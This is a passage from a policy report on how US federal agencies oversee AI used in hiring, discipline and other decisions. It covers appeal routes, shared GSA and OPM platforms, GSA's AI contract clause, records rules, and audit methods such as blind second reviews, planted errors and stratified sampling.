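| An unlawful employment practice, such as an assessment unrelated to the job, in which OPM had a part | The Board | 30 days |

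None of these routes covers a simple mistake about one résumé. She cannot show that the software discriminated against her, and she is not a veteran. The third route might help if the whole assessment bore no reasonable relation to the job, but the assessment was sound and the software misread her answer. Reconsideration is therefore, in practice, the only remedy for the most ordinary kind of AI error.

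Employees facing serious discipline are much better placed to challenge an AI-assisted decision. Before firing, demoting or suspending a tenured employee for more than 14 days over misconduct, most agencies must give written notice with specific reasons, let the employee see the material they relied on, and consider the employee's reply. The employee can then usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board within 30 days, and the agency has to prove its case. If a supervisor based the charge on an AI summary of the employee's emails, that material should include the summary, and the employee can point out its errors. Probationary employees and some others have fewer rights.

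These protections are weaker for less serious decisions. An employee who misses a promotion or gets a lower rating because of an AI-written performance summary usually cannot go to the Board. She can claim discrimination or file a grievance, an internal complaint that may end in arbitration if a union contract covers her. Many employees lost such contracts after a March 2025 executive order removed their agencies from collective bargaining. AI is more likely to influence ratings and promotions than firings, because agencies rate and promote employees far more often than they fire them.

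### Why appeals find only some errors

An appeal corrects an error only if the error hurt someone, that person challenged it, and the second reviewer noticed it. The share of all errors that appeals correct is therefore

h × a × d

where h is the share of errors that hurt the person concerned, a is the share of those people who appeal, and d is the catch rate of whoever hears the appeal.

Suppose half of the hypothetical agency's 8,000 wrong outputs are wrongful rejections. If one in twenty of those 4,000 applicants asks for reconsideration and the reviewers catch 70% of the errors, the agency corrects 140 rejections. That is 3.5% of the wrongful ones and less than 2% of all errors. A manager who saw only 140 successful challenges among 200,000 applications might conclude that the software was excellent.

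The other 4,000 errors favored the applicant, so nobody complains about them. ICE's mistake with new recruits, another case reported by The Independent, also favored the people affected. Recruits whom the software wrongly put in the shorter training course had little reason to object, even if they noticed, so staff had to find the mistake.

Many people with a valid complaint never file one. They may believe the rejection letter or not know that software read their résumés. A candidate ranked 80th learns only that someone else got the job. Those who do appeal are probably more confident and better informed than the rest, so an agency may hear about errors from only a narrow group of applicants.

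If the agency told applicants in the rejection letter that software had screened their applications and which requirement it found missing, those wrongly rejected could see the error at once. Suppose this raised the share who ask for reconsideration to one in five among all 30,000 rejected applicants. The agency would have 6,000 files to reread, which takes 1,200 hours at 12 minutes each, and would correct 560 errors. That is no more corrections per hour than if a person read every rejection beforehand, unless wrongly rejected applicants are more likely to ask than the rest. It takes fewer hours in total but leaves 3,440 wrongful rejections in place.

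People who receive public benefits are often in a stronger position than job applicants to contest a decision. Someone whose payments stop notices immediately, and the law usually entitles her to a hearing. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban nevertheless find that failures of automated systems do more widespread harm than human mistakes and are harder to trace and contest. In Michigan, litigation over faulty software that looked for unemployment insurance fraud led to $75 million in state liability. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban count programs that follow fixed rules as AI, so not every system they discuss would fall under M-25-21, but how the software works has little effect on how hard a decision is to contest. If hearings failed to stop errors early for people who had lost their income, agencies should expect even less from reconsideration requests by applicants who may never suspect a mistake.

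A successful appeal can still help people who did not appeal, if the agency checks whether the same error affected them. When the second specialist finds the missing year of experience, the program office can look up everyone else with the same job title on their résumé whom the software rejected, so one appeal might correct fifty files. This requires whoever hears appeals to tell the program office why each one succeeded, and the program office must be able to reopen decisions that nobody challenged. M-25-21 requires agencies to use feedback from the public, where appropriate, but it does not require them to look for other applicants affected by the same error.

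## Shared platforms and contracts across agencies

An agency that discovers its screening software misread a job title can correct its own files. If a dozen other agencies use the same software, their files probably contain the same error, but those agencies may not find out unless someone tells them.

Agencies already share a good deal of AI. GSA runs a chatbot platform for the whole government and negotiates prices with AI vendors, and OPM is adding AI features to the hiring systems that other agencies use. This sharing lets a few experts do, once, the work that every agency would otherwise repeat or skip. But an agency cannot hand over the parts of oversight that depend on its own purposes, applicants and reviewers.

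### One hiring tool at 40 agencies

Suppose OPM adds résumé-screening software to USA Staffing, and 40 agencies switch it on.

| Task | What OPM could do once | What each agency still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Have experts assess the software | Authorize it for the agency's own systems and data |
| Testing | Test it on résumés from many agencies | Test it on the agency's own jobs and applicants |
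| Logging | Record each output, who opened the file and what they decided | Look for officials who approve without reading, and act on it |
| Contract terms | Negotiate data protection and notice of model changes | Decide who acts on a notice, and how |
| Training | Teach how the tool works and where it tends to fail | Teach staff how to use it in the agency's own procedure |
| Risk label | Supply the facts about the tool | Decide whether its own use is high-impact |

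Security is the easiest part to share. Under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, agencies can reuse one assessment of a product. Each agency should still get authorization from its own official before deploying an AI system, according to M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI.

Testing is harder to share because a good average can hide poor results at one agency. Suppose OPM tests the software on 5,000 résumés, drawn in proportion to each agency's applications, and finds that it misjudges about 4% of them. An agency with 1% of the applications supplies 50 of those résumés. If the software misjudges about 12% of that agency's applicants, perhaps because most of them are seasonal firefighters with many short jobs, OPM would find about six errors there instead of the two expected at the average rate, and nobody looking at the average would notice. If the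 agency carefully checked 400 of its own files, it would find about 48 errors instead of the expected 16.

M-25-22 supports this kind of local test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that agencies doing an independent evaluation should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble what the system will handle in use, which for the firefighting agency means firefighters' résumés.

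Even a perfect test of the software would not show how many errors reach applicants, because that also depends on how many each agency's reviewers catch. OPM could help agencies measure this.

### What the shared services let an agency monitor

USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025, has three parts: a chatbot that offers several companies' models, a connection that lets an agency's own software use those models, and a management console. GSA advertises the console as a way to see how employees use the service, track costs in real time and consult the USAi team's tests of each model's performance, accuracy and safety. The platform also records when users log in, what they click and which models they request. Early demonstrations included central logging and support for the AI inventory, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*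 (2025).

A manager can therefore see that 400 employees used the chatbot on Tuesday and what it cost, but usage figures do not show whether the answers were right or whether anyone checked them. The shared tests are more useful for choosing a model. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said at a FedScoop event that agencies could compare models head to head, including for bias. However, a high score on a general test does not show how well a model summarizes one agency's personnel files.

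USAi began as a free trial. GSA later announced on its *Partnerships* page that the trial had ended and that it was setting rates for a paid shared service. GSA told GAO that it was pursuing usage-based charges rather than per-employee licenses because it expected most employees to use the service only lightly. That pricing should suit a small agency with a few regular users.

OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating with technology vendors on behalf of the whole government, started in April 2025. By August it had produced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and GSA was still adding vendors in October 2026. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported a deal with (US)AI, a Maryland company separate from the similarly named USAi platform. A OneGov agreement is a way to buy software and does not by itself give an agency any monitoring.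 The product and the contract terms determine what the agency can see.

OPM's shared tools matter more for decisions about staff. USAJOBS lists job announcements, USA Staffing handles applications, USA Hire provides online assessments, and USA Performance manages performance plans and ratings. OPM said in August 2026 that it would keep adding AI features to all four and to USA Class, its tool for classifying positions. There seems to be no public account of what agencies will be able to monitor in those features, such as the software's error rate for their own applicants or how often their officials disagree with a recommendation.

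*AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025) describes an OPM governance board that reviews each of the agency's AI projects and a dashboard that flags unregistered systems. OPM can use these controls to confirm that a system exists and has been reviewed, but the Interior Department would not learn from them if the software misjudged its firefighters. Ashmore also wrote that OPM did no AI research and development of its own and relied on vendors' tools, so a screening feature in USA Staffing would probably depend on a vendor's model. A change to that model would then pass through OPM to every agency using the feature.

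OPM's Artificial Intelligence Governance and Adoption Program (AI GAP) helps agencies on request, and officials can compare experience through the council of Chief AI Officers. Either could warn 40 agencies about a fault that one of them had found, although neither is a monitoring system.

### What vendors must disclose and allow

M-25-22 leaves most contract terms to each agency. It tells agencies to involve people who understand law, privacy, security and civil rights as well as purchasing. Their contracts should cover data use, intellectual property and dependence on a single vendor. Agencies should assess early whether a system is likely to support a high-impact use, so vendors know what documentation they must provide. OMB encourages testing before an agency awards a contract, and expects agencies to be able to monitor the system afterwards.

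GSA has gone further by issuing a standard clause for contracts that involve large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* reports that the final version was announced on September 28, 2026 and took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking is complete. Contracting officers may, but need not, add the clause to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so some older contracts may lack it.

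GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the software handles government data, and it overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers of AI, highlights several of the clause's terms on testing and model changes.

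| Situation | What the vendor must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A change materially worsens bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness | Tell the government within seven calendar days | The clock starts when the vendor identifies the change |
| The vendor replaces a model | Let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days (15 for a minor version) | Requires only "reasonable efforts" |
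| Another company retires the underlying model | Pass on the notice within five business days | Requires only "best efforts" to provide the new model early |
| The vendor materially violates the clause | Tell the contracting officer within 72 hours | The vendor has to recognize the violation |
| The government wants to run automated tests | Provide tools to test the system as its staff actually use it | Requires only "best efforts" |
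| The government wants to see what an agent did | Provide a summary of its recorded steps, sources and human reviewers' access | Covers only what the system does and records |

The notice rule deals with silent updates, in which a vendor changes a model without changing its name. But a vendor may not detect a change that harms only one task. An update could make a model better at most tasks but worse at recognizing military job titles, and the vendor's own tests might show only improvement. If OPM bought the tool, the notice would presumably go to OPM first, and the other agencies would depend on OPM to pass it on.

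The period for trying a new model is more useful, provided the agency has a test ready. Checking 400 files takes 80 hours, or a week for two people. An agency that first had to collect the files and agree on the right answers might use all 15 days. Agencies would have had more time in Zava's example of an actual retirement. On September 30, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30. Under the clause's five-day rule, a contractor would have had to tell its government customers by October 7, 54 days before the retirement.

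The government may also suspend use of a model at any time. This is valuable if software is rejecting qualified applicants, but suspending a shared tool could stop screening at 40 agencies at once, so each agency needs a way to process applications without it.

### Praise and criticism of the clause

Companies had objected strongly to the June draft. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it, and Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others worried it might exclude open-source AI. Under the final clause, vendors do not have to pass its foreign-control requirements down to fully open models and other open-source components. This exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

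GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which a 2025 executive order requires of models that agencies buy. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and a clearer definition of the information about government activity that vendors must protect. She considers the unbiased AI requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data.

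The clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means. She fears officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Anex-Ries sees a similar but smaller risk in the new duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. The industry group Alliance for Digital Innovation saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the federal market.

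McSherry's objection matters for oversight as well as for vendors. Two testers can check each other's finding that a tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants. If they were looking for ideological content instead, they could disagree about every answer, and the result would be a poor basis for suspending the tool.

### What GAO found in 13 acquisitions

To get good terms when they buy AI, agencies need people who know what to ask for. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, analyzing 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewing the officials involved. It also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mainly about government-wide work.

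All five agencies told GAO they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials working on a Veterans Affairs system for benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Homeland Security staff buying a tool to detect cyber threats reported delays caused by a shortage of data scientists and security specialists. These agencies are among the largest in the government, so smaller ones are unlikely to find it easier to get such expertise.

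All five also struggled to determine how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist because AI services vary so much. GSA was running leading models through a set of tests for USAi, partly to see whether new versions justified their higher prices.

Shared contracts saved time but sometimes weakened oversight. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, and used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Under that contract, FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. GSA planned to add its new clause in November 2026 to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of vendors and prices that many agencies buy from. The clause could give later buyers in FEMA's position more ability to require such testing.

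Agencies can also acquire AI without asking for it. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that was not in the requirements. Similarly, a new AI feature could appear in the OPM hiring systems that an agency's staff already use. Someone at the agency then has to notice the feature and decide whether the agency's use of it is high-impact before specialists start relying on it.

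None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied was systematically recording what it learned. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell different types of dwellings apart, and they expected it to have trouble in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down for other users of the same contract. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because it added too little for its cost. The department did not document why, although it had other AI projects for suicide prevention.

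M-25-22 says agencies should share what they learn from buying AI through an online repository that GSA develops. GAO recommended that four agencies, including Homeland Security, require their officials to collect these lessons, including good contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. All four agreed. Homeland Security aimed to update its guidance by July 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

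GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they do not show how common these problems are. None of the tools made or supported decisions about employees or job applicants. GAO reviewed the agencies' policies as of September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. Still, officials at all five agencies said they had been left to figure out AI purchasing on their own. This is a strong reason for agencies to share more of that work.

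A repository of purchasing lessons would be too slow to alert agencies to some faults. If one agency discovers that a shared tool misreads a job title, the other 39 need to know that same week, while they can still restore applicants to their lists.

### One shared tool or several independent ones

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply for similar jobs at three agencies, and screening software wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants. The agencies could share one tool, which makes the same mistake each time it reads the same résumé, or use three tools whose mistakes are unrelated.

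| Result without human review | One shared tool | Three independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | 400 | About 1,153 |
| People wrongly rejected by all three agencies | 400 | Fewer than one |

The average error rate is the same, but a shared tool's errors all fall on the same 400 people, who lose every chance they had. With independent tools, errors affect nearly three times as many people, but almost all of them remain under consideration somewhere. Most people would probably choose independent tools if they did not know which applicant they would be.

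Agencies would find it hard to buy truly independent tools, though. Different vendors may build on the same model, and research on correlated errors has found that even different developers' models often make the same mistakes. If half of each tool's errors came from a common weakness, all three agencies would wrongly reject the same 200 or so people. Buying tools from three vendors can therefore take three times as much effort while removing only part of the problem.

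A shared tool also makes a fault easier to find, if the agencies pool their checks. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 4% to 8%, and each of the 40 agencies rereads ten randomly chosen files a month. One agency would expect to find 0.4 errors before the update and 0.8 after it, too small a difference to reveal the fault. Across all 40 agencies, the expected total would rise from about 16 errors in 400 files to about 32, and someone adding up the results would see the increase. These checks take each agency two hours a month. If the agencies used 40 unrelated tools, each would have to check 400 of its own files to be as sure, which would take 80 hours.

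Small agencies gain the most from sharing a tool. One that receives 2,000 applications a year could read all of them in 400 hours, while an 80-hour monthly check of its own AI tool would take 960 hours a year. It also could not afford specialists to test a model or negotiate with a large AI company. Without a shared tool, it would probably use an untested one or none. But a small agency supplies few of the pooled files, so a fault that affects only its own applicants would stay hidden. OPM could address this by drawing extra files from small agencies and reporting their results separately.

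All of this depends on whoever runs the shared service. The OPM unit behind USAJOBS and USA Staffing has lost more than half its staff, and if it tests too little, 40 agencies will have a poorly tested tool. OPM could limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to four agencies first and comparing their results with those of the other 36 for a month. The clause's 30-day overlap between old and new models would allow that for a major version, but for a minor one the agencies would have to negotiate more than the 15-day minimum.

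## Records and audits that test whether oversight works

If OPM gives a new model to four agencies and compares their results with those of the other 36, the comparison requires a record of which model produced each output. Agencies have to start keeping these records before anything goes wrong, because they usually cannot reconstruct them later.

### The record of one decision

Suppose the file of the hypothetical applicant whose year of experience was not counted holds only her résumé, the result "does not meet minimum qualifications" and a specialist's approval. An inspector could find the year in the résumé and conclude that the rejection was wrong, but could not tell how it happened. The software may have missed the year and the specialist approved its answer without looking, or the software may have found the year and the specialist believed that work under another job title did not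 count. An agency that assumed the wrong cause might retrain a specialist who knows the rules but has no time to read résumés.

A fuller record would settle the question.

| What the agency keeps | What the inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The application as the software received it | Whether the year of experience was there to find |
| The model's version and instructions | Whether an update caused the error, and which other files to check |
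| The output and the passages it cited | What the specialist had in front of her |
| The documents the specialist opened, and when | Whether she looked at the résumé before deciding |
| The time she spent | Whether she could have read it |
| Any change she made, and her reason | Whether she understood the rule |

The records of the specialist's behavior are the least reliable. She can open a résumé without reading it, or leave it open while she is at lunch. Viewing times are most useful when they are very short, since nobody reads a five-page résumé in 20 seconds. The agency depends on its contract with the vendor to find out which version of the model was used.

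### When AI material is a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and forbids them from destroying records except on an approved schedule. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 21, 2026), whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system. Using AI does not by itself create a record.

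An AI output, such as a résumé summary that a specialist relies on, is probably a record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. Prompts are probably records if the agency saves them and employees circulate them or use them for more than personal convenience. Research results that nobody uses and rough notes that stay with their author are probably not records. Material on a vendor's platform, such as ChatGPT, does not necessarily count as received by the agency.

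This leaves a gap for staff chatbots. A manager might paste ten performance summaries into a chatbot, ask whom to put forward for promotion, and then write her own recommendation. She relied on the answer, which counts toward making it a record. But the National Archives describes outputs as likely records when someone has captured and saved them in an agency system, and she may not have done that. If she didn't, the agency would have her recommendation but not the chatbot's answer behind it. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their interactions with AI.

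Agencies may also destroy some records quickly. They can delete a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days and not required for a legal or financial obligation, as soon as they no longer need it. They can delete an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create a later record. An agency could argue that the AI's summary was intermediary because the specialist used it to write her determination. If the agency deleted the summary that afternoon, a later inspector would have only the résumé, the result and the approval.

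The guidance does not require agencies to delete any of this. Each agency decides what counts as a record, and its policies must allow scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of the people affected. An agency that also follows OPM's advice to keep hiring actions auditable has a good reason to store the summary with the hiring file. Agencies also have a practical reason to leave most chatbot use out of their records. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's count of more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May, and an archive of everything they typed would mostly contain reworded emails.

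The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* is more useful for decisions about people. It advises agencies to use risk to decide which AI outputs to keep, along with the prompts, inputs and sources behind them. A US agency could adopt the same approach for hiring, pay, promotion and discipline without waiting for new guidance.

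### Logs about employees

An agency can use the same log to check whether a specialist opened a résumé and to see how she spent her day. In one scenario from the National Archives' guidance, an agency logs everything its employees do on an AI platform. Its security office suspects an employee of misusing resources and uses her log from a certain period in an investigation. The log then becomes a federal record and goes into the case file. The guidance expressly does not set privacy policy, so agencies have to decide for themselves who may look at such logs and why.

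Employees who know that their supervisor sees how long they spend on each résumé may also lengthen their recorded times without reading more carefully. A specialist can leave each résumé open for four minutes while she does something else, and her log will look better than that of a colleague who reads quickly and well.

An agency could avoid some of this by reporting times by team and letting auditors open logs that name individual reviewers only after a sample of decisions has turned up a problem. It could also tell reviewers in advance what it collects and when it deletes it. The logs can also protect reviewers, since they may be the only evidence that a specialist had 2.4 minutes per file. But an agency can measure how well its staff review AI without watching anyone's screen, by rereading a sample of finished files.

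### Why the override rate misleads

A manager with a review log will probably start by counting overrides. As before, let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Then

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

The override log includes both the AI errors that reviewers corrected and the correct outputs that they wrongly changed. Three offices that each review 10,000 files could all report a 1% override rate.

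| AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (d) | Correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | Overrides | Files wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 4% | 25% | 0% | 100 | 300 |
| 4% | 0% | 1.04% | 100 | 500 |

The last office would have done better with no reviewers. Trends in the override rate are no easier to interpret. If the rate falls from 3% to 1% over a year, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A manager who responded by requiring a rate of at least 2% would mostly teach reviewers to change something occasionally to meet the requirement.

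*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article on overseeing government AI, suggests using override rates as a warning sign. If an official never overrides the software, or seems to do so at random, Caputo would treat that as evidence that meaningful oversight is missing. He would also look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

A specialist's record of never overriding the software is a warning sign only if the software makes enough mistakes. At an error rate of 4%, a specialist who handles 1,000 files would see about 40 errors. Even if she caught only one in five, the chance of her overriding none would be roughly one in 7,500. At an error rate of 0.1%, she would see about one error, so a log with no overrides would not be surprising.

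Override rates are better for comparing specialists, provided a computer assigns the files at random so that each specialist sees about the same share of errors. If one specialist overrides the software on 60 of 2,000 files and another on 10 of 2,000, the software's error rate does not explain the difference. An auditor would still have to reread some of the files to learn which specialist was right.

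### Planted errors and blind second reviews

To tell the three offices apart, an agency needs files for which it knows the right answer, and it can get some by inventing them. The hypothetical agency could slip 100 invented applications, each with a wrong AI output, into the 40,000 files its specialists read carefully in a year. If the specialists catch 25 of the wrong outputs, their catch rate is about 25%, with a margin of error from roughly 17% to 35%. If they catch nearly all of them, the agency looks much more like the first office.

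With estimates of d and f, the agency can also recover the software's error rate from the log:

e = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

If reviewers override 3% of outputs, catch 70% of errors (d) and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs (f), the error rate is about 2.9%. An agency that assumed f was zero would estimate the error rate at 4.3%. Estimating f takes more test files than estimating d, because reviewers rarely change a correct output. An f of 1% would produce only about five wrongful changes in 500 invented applications with correct outputs.

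The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. If the test used only swapped dates, reviewers who usually miss misapplied hiring rules would seem better than they are. The errors also have to be rare, since people catch more errors when errors are common, and 100 in 40,000 is rare enough. The agency should invent the applicants or copy closed files, because if it altered a live file and the reviewer missed the error, a real person would lose a chance at a job. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which files are tests.

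A blind second review uses real files instead. Another specialist decides a random sample of finished cases from the résumés alone, without the AI's output or the earlier decision. Where the two disagree, a third person settles the case. With 400 files, this is what each of the three offices would expect to find:

| Office | Overrides in the log | Wrong AI outputs | Wrong decisions after review |
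|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Catches a quarter | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Catches none and spoils some correct outputs | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The rereading takes 80 hours at 12 minutes per file. The second reader also makes mistakes. If she is wrong about 5% of the time, she will raise about 20 false disagreements, which adds about four hours of work for the third person. If everyone in the office misunderstands the same rule, all three readers will agree on the wrong answer. Planted errors can expose this shared misunderstanding, as long as whoever writes them knows the rule. The second office's dozen wrong decisions affected real people whom the agency can still try to help, so there is good reason to use both methods.

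### How many files to check

An auditor who rereads 300 random files and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. If 1% of all files were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of files, so a clean sample of 100 only rules out rates above about 3%.

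At an agency with 200,000 applications, a limit of 1% allows up to 2,000 wrong results. The limit also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. If she catches only 70% of them, the limit after finding no errors in 300 files is about 1.4%.

A simple random sample contains few rejections, which are the files that matter most. In the hypothetical agency, the software recommends rejecting 30,000 applicants and advancing 170,000, and half of its 8,000 errors are wrongful rejections. A random sample of 600 files would include about 90 rejections, from which the auditor could estimate an error rate among rejections of 13%, plus or minus seven percentage points. If the auditor instead drew 300 rejections and 300 advancements, the margin for rejections would narrow to about four points, and the review would take the same number of hours.

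She then has to weight the two groups back to their real sizes.

| Recommendation | Files | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Files each one stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 30,000 | 300 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Advance | 170,000 | 300 | 7 | about 567 | about 3,970 |

The estimated total is just under 8,000 errors, or about 4%. Without the weights, dividing 47 errors by 600 files would have given 7.8%, nearly double the weighted estimate. An agency can use the same method to check a small group of applicants, such as those with military careers.

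This sample tests the software. To find out what happens to applicants after human review, she has to draw the sample from final decisions.

### The inventory as evidence

The public inventory is the only government-wide list, so an auditor choosing which tools to test would naturally start there. It works as a rough directory but is much weaker evidence that safeguards exist, because agencies write their own entries and often nobody checks them.

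In a December 2023 audit, GAO found that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every AI use they reported. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. A 2024 GAO audit of Homeland Security found that the office compiling the department's AI inventory had removed entries that did not meet the reporting criteria, but relied on the department's components to identify AI correctly. One of the two cybersecurity tools in the inventory was not AI. Staff who worked on it told GAO they did not understand how to get an entry removed, and it was still listed in November 2023. A later audit by the department's inspector general found no formal process for validating the data in the department's mandated AI reports, according to Biometric Update.

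Reporting has improved since then, but not enough for an audit. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. In a majority of all entries, the agency did not explain how it developed or obtained the tool. The inventories also left out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team.

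Missing identifiers make it hard to follow a tool over time. OMB requires a permanent ID for each use, but FedScoop reported that not every agency maintains them. If an agency renames "résumé assistant" as "applicant review support", an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is the same tool or a replacement, and might miss a change in its risk label.

Sorelle Friedler, the former White House adviser, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its risk management more fully in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department might still be taking the same care without publishing it, but the reduced detail gave her much less confidence. Auditors should save each year's file because the newest one may contain less.

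Corrections can take years. GAO recommended in 2023 that Veterans Affairs complete its inventory and bring it into line with the instructions. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the department had still not done so by September 2025.

### GAO's framework and the hiring tool

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in June 2021, after consulting 23 experts at a forum the previous September. It contains 31 key practices in four parts. Each practice comes with questions to ask, audit procedures and the types of evidence an auditor should collect. Applied to the résumé tool, the parts might look like this:

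| Part | Practices | What GAO looks for | A question about the résumé tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Clear goals, skilled staff, technical specifications | What rate of wrongful rejection will the agency accept? | A written limit and the name of whoever set it |
| Data | 8 | Known sources, connected data streams, checks for bias | Do the test résumés resemble the agency's applicants? | The list of test files, broken down by career type |
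| Performance | 9 | Tests of each component and of the whole system | How many wrong results remain after specialists review them? | Planted errors and blind second reviews |
| Monitoring | 5 | Continued reliability and relevance | Has anyone repeated the tests since the last model update? | Dated results for each version |

The performance part of GAO's guidance matters most for testing oversight. GAO describes components as hardware and software, so the test of the whole system has to cover the specialists' reviews.

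GAO's 2021 framework is older than the chatbots that most employees now use, which reached the public in late 2022. GAO does not seem to have replaced it, and *AI Strategy* (2026), which GAO published in August, still relies on it. The framework's broad questions are still useful, but an auditor of an AI agent would have to add questions about permissions, irreversible steps and shutdown.

In its 2024 Homeland Security audit, GAO applied 11 of the framework's practices to Automated PII Detection, which flags possible personal information in reports of cyber threats. An analyst then confirms or rejects each flag. The department had fully implemented four of the 11 practices, according to a Federal News Network interview with Candice Wright, a GAO director.

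That tool would suit a test with planted errors. A tester could insert harmless text that the software wrongly flags and see whether analysts reject the flag. The tester could also insert made-up personal details that the software misses, which even careful analysts would miss if they review only flagged items.

### What auditors have examined so far

No GAO or inspector general audit appears to have measured how many AI mistakes federal reviewers catch. The published work mostly covers governance, security and inventories. GAO's 2026 report on the Internal Revenue Service found that several bodies oversaw individual AI uses but none managed the agency's AI investments as a whole. Inspectors at the Agriculture Department found 73 AI uses without security authorization, and two of the nine authorized uses lacked required security documents. These findings do not show whether anyone reads the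 AI output.

The Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) comes closest to testing whether oversight works. The department gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots that they may use with patient information. The inspectors found 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another through an internal application. They classified 79 as clinical, most of them for drafting medical notes.

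Veterans Affairs had not labeled either chatbot high-impact. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot can write a new entry for a patient's record. The department had applied the high-impact safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. Clinicians were using the chatbots for much the same work without those safeguards.

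The inspectors then looked for harm in the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. They found no mention of AI. This is probably because nobody would have known to mention it, though it may be that AI had contributed to no incidents. The form had no category for AI, and the department could not identify which records a chatbot had helped write. If a clinician missed an invented symptom in a draft note, the error would look like the clinician's own.

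The review had some effect even though it did not measure a catch rate. After an early warning in January 2026, the department added patient safety staff to an AI subcommittee and began working with the Defense Department to add an AI category to the reporting system. It plans to finish guidance and quality checks for clinical use of chatbots by April 2027. The inspectors found that neither chatbot could search the web, but the department had turned on search in one of them by the time the report came out in June.

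Auditors also rely on human review when they use AI. The same inspectors used Copilot to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals. They did not report how many mistakes they found. GAO requires people to review AI-generated content before it informs an audit. It rates its own maturity in each area of AI management as "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels. Either office could plant errors in its own files to test whether reviewers catch them and publish the results, which would give agencies an example to follow.

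### Who should do the testing

Caputo wants courts to defer to audits rather than to agencies' expertise when AI is involved. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system it relies on for rules or individual decisions. The dossier would cover the system's data, tests, monitoring, changes and the people responsible. It would also record whether a person reviews every output and whether reviewers use their discretion. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw.

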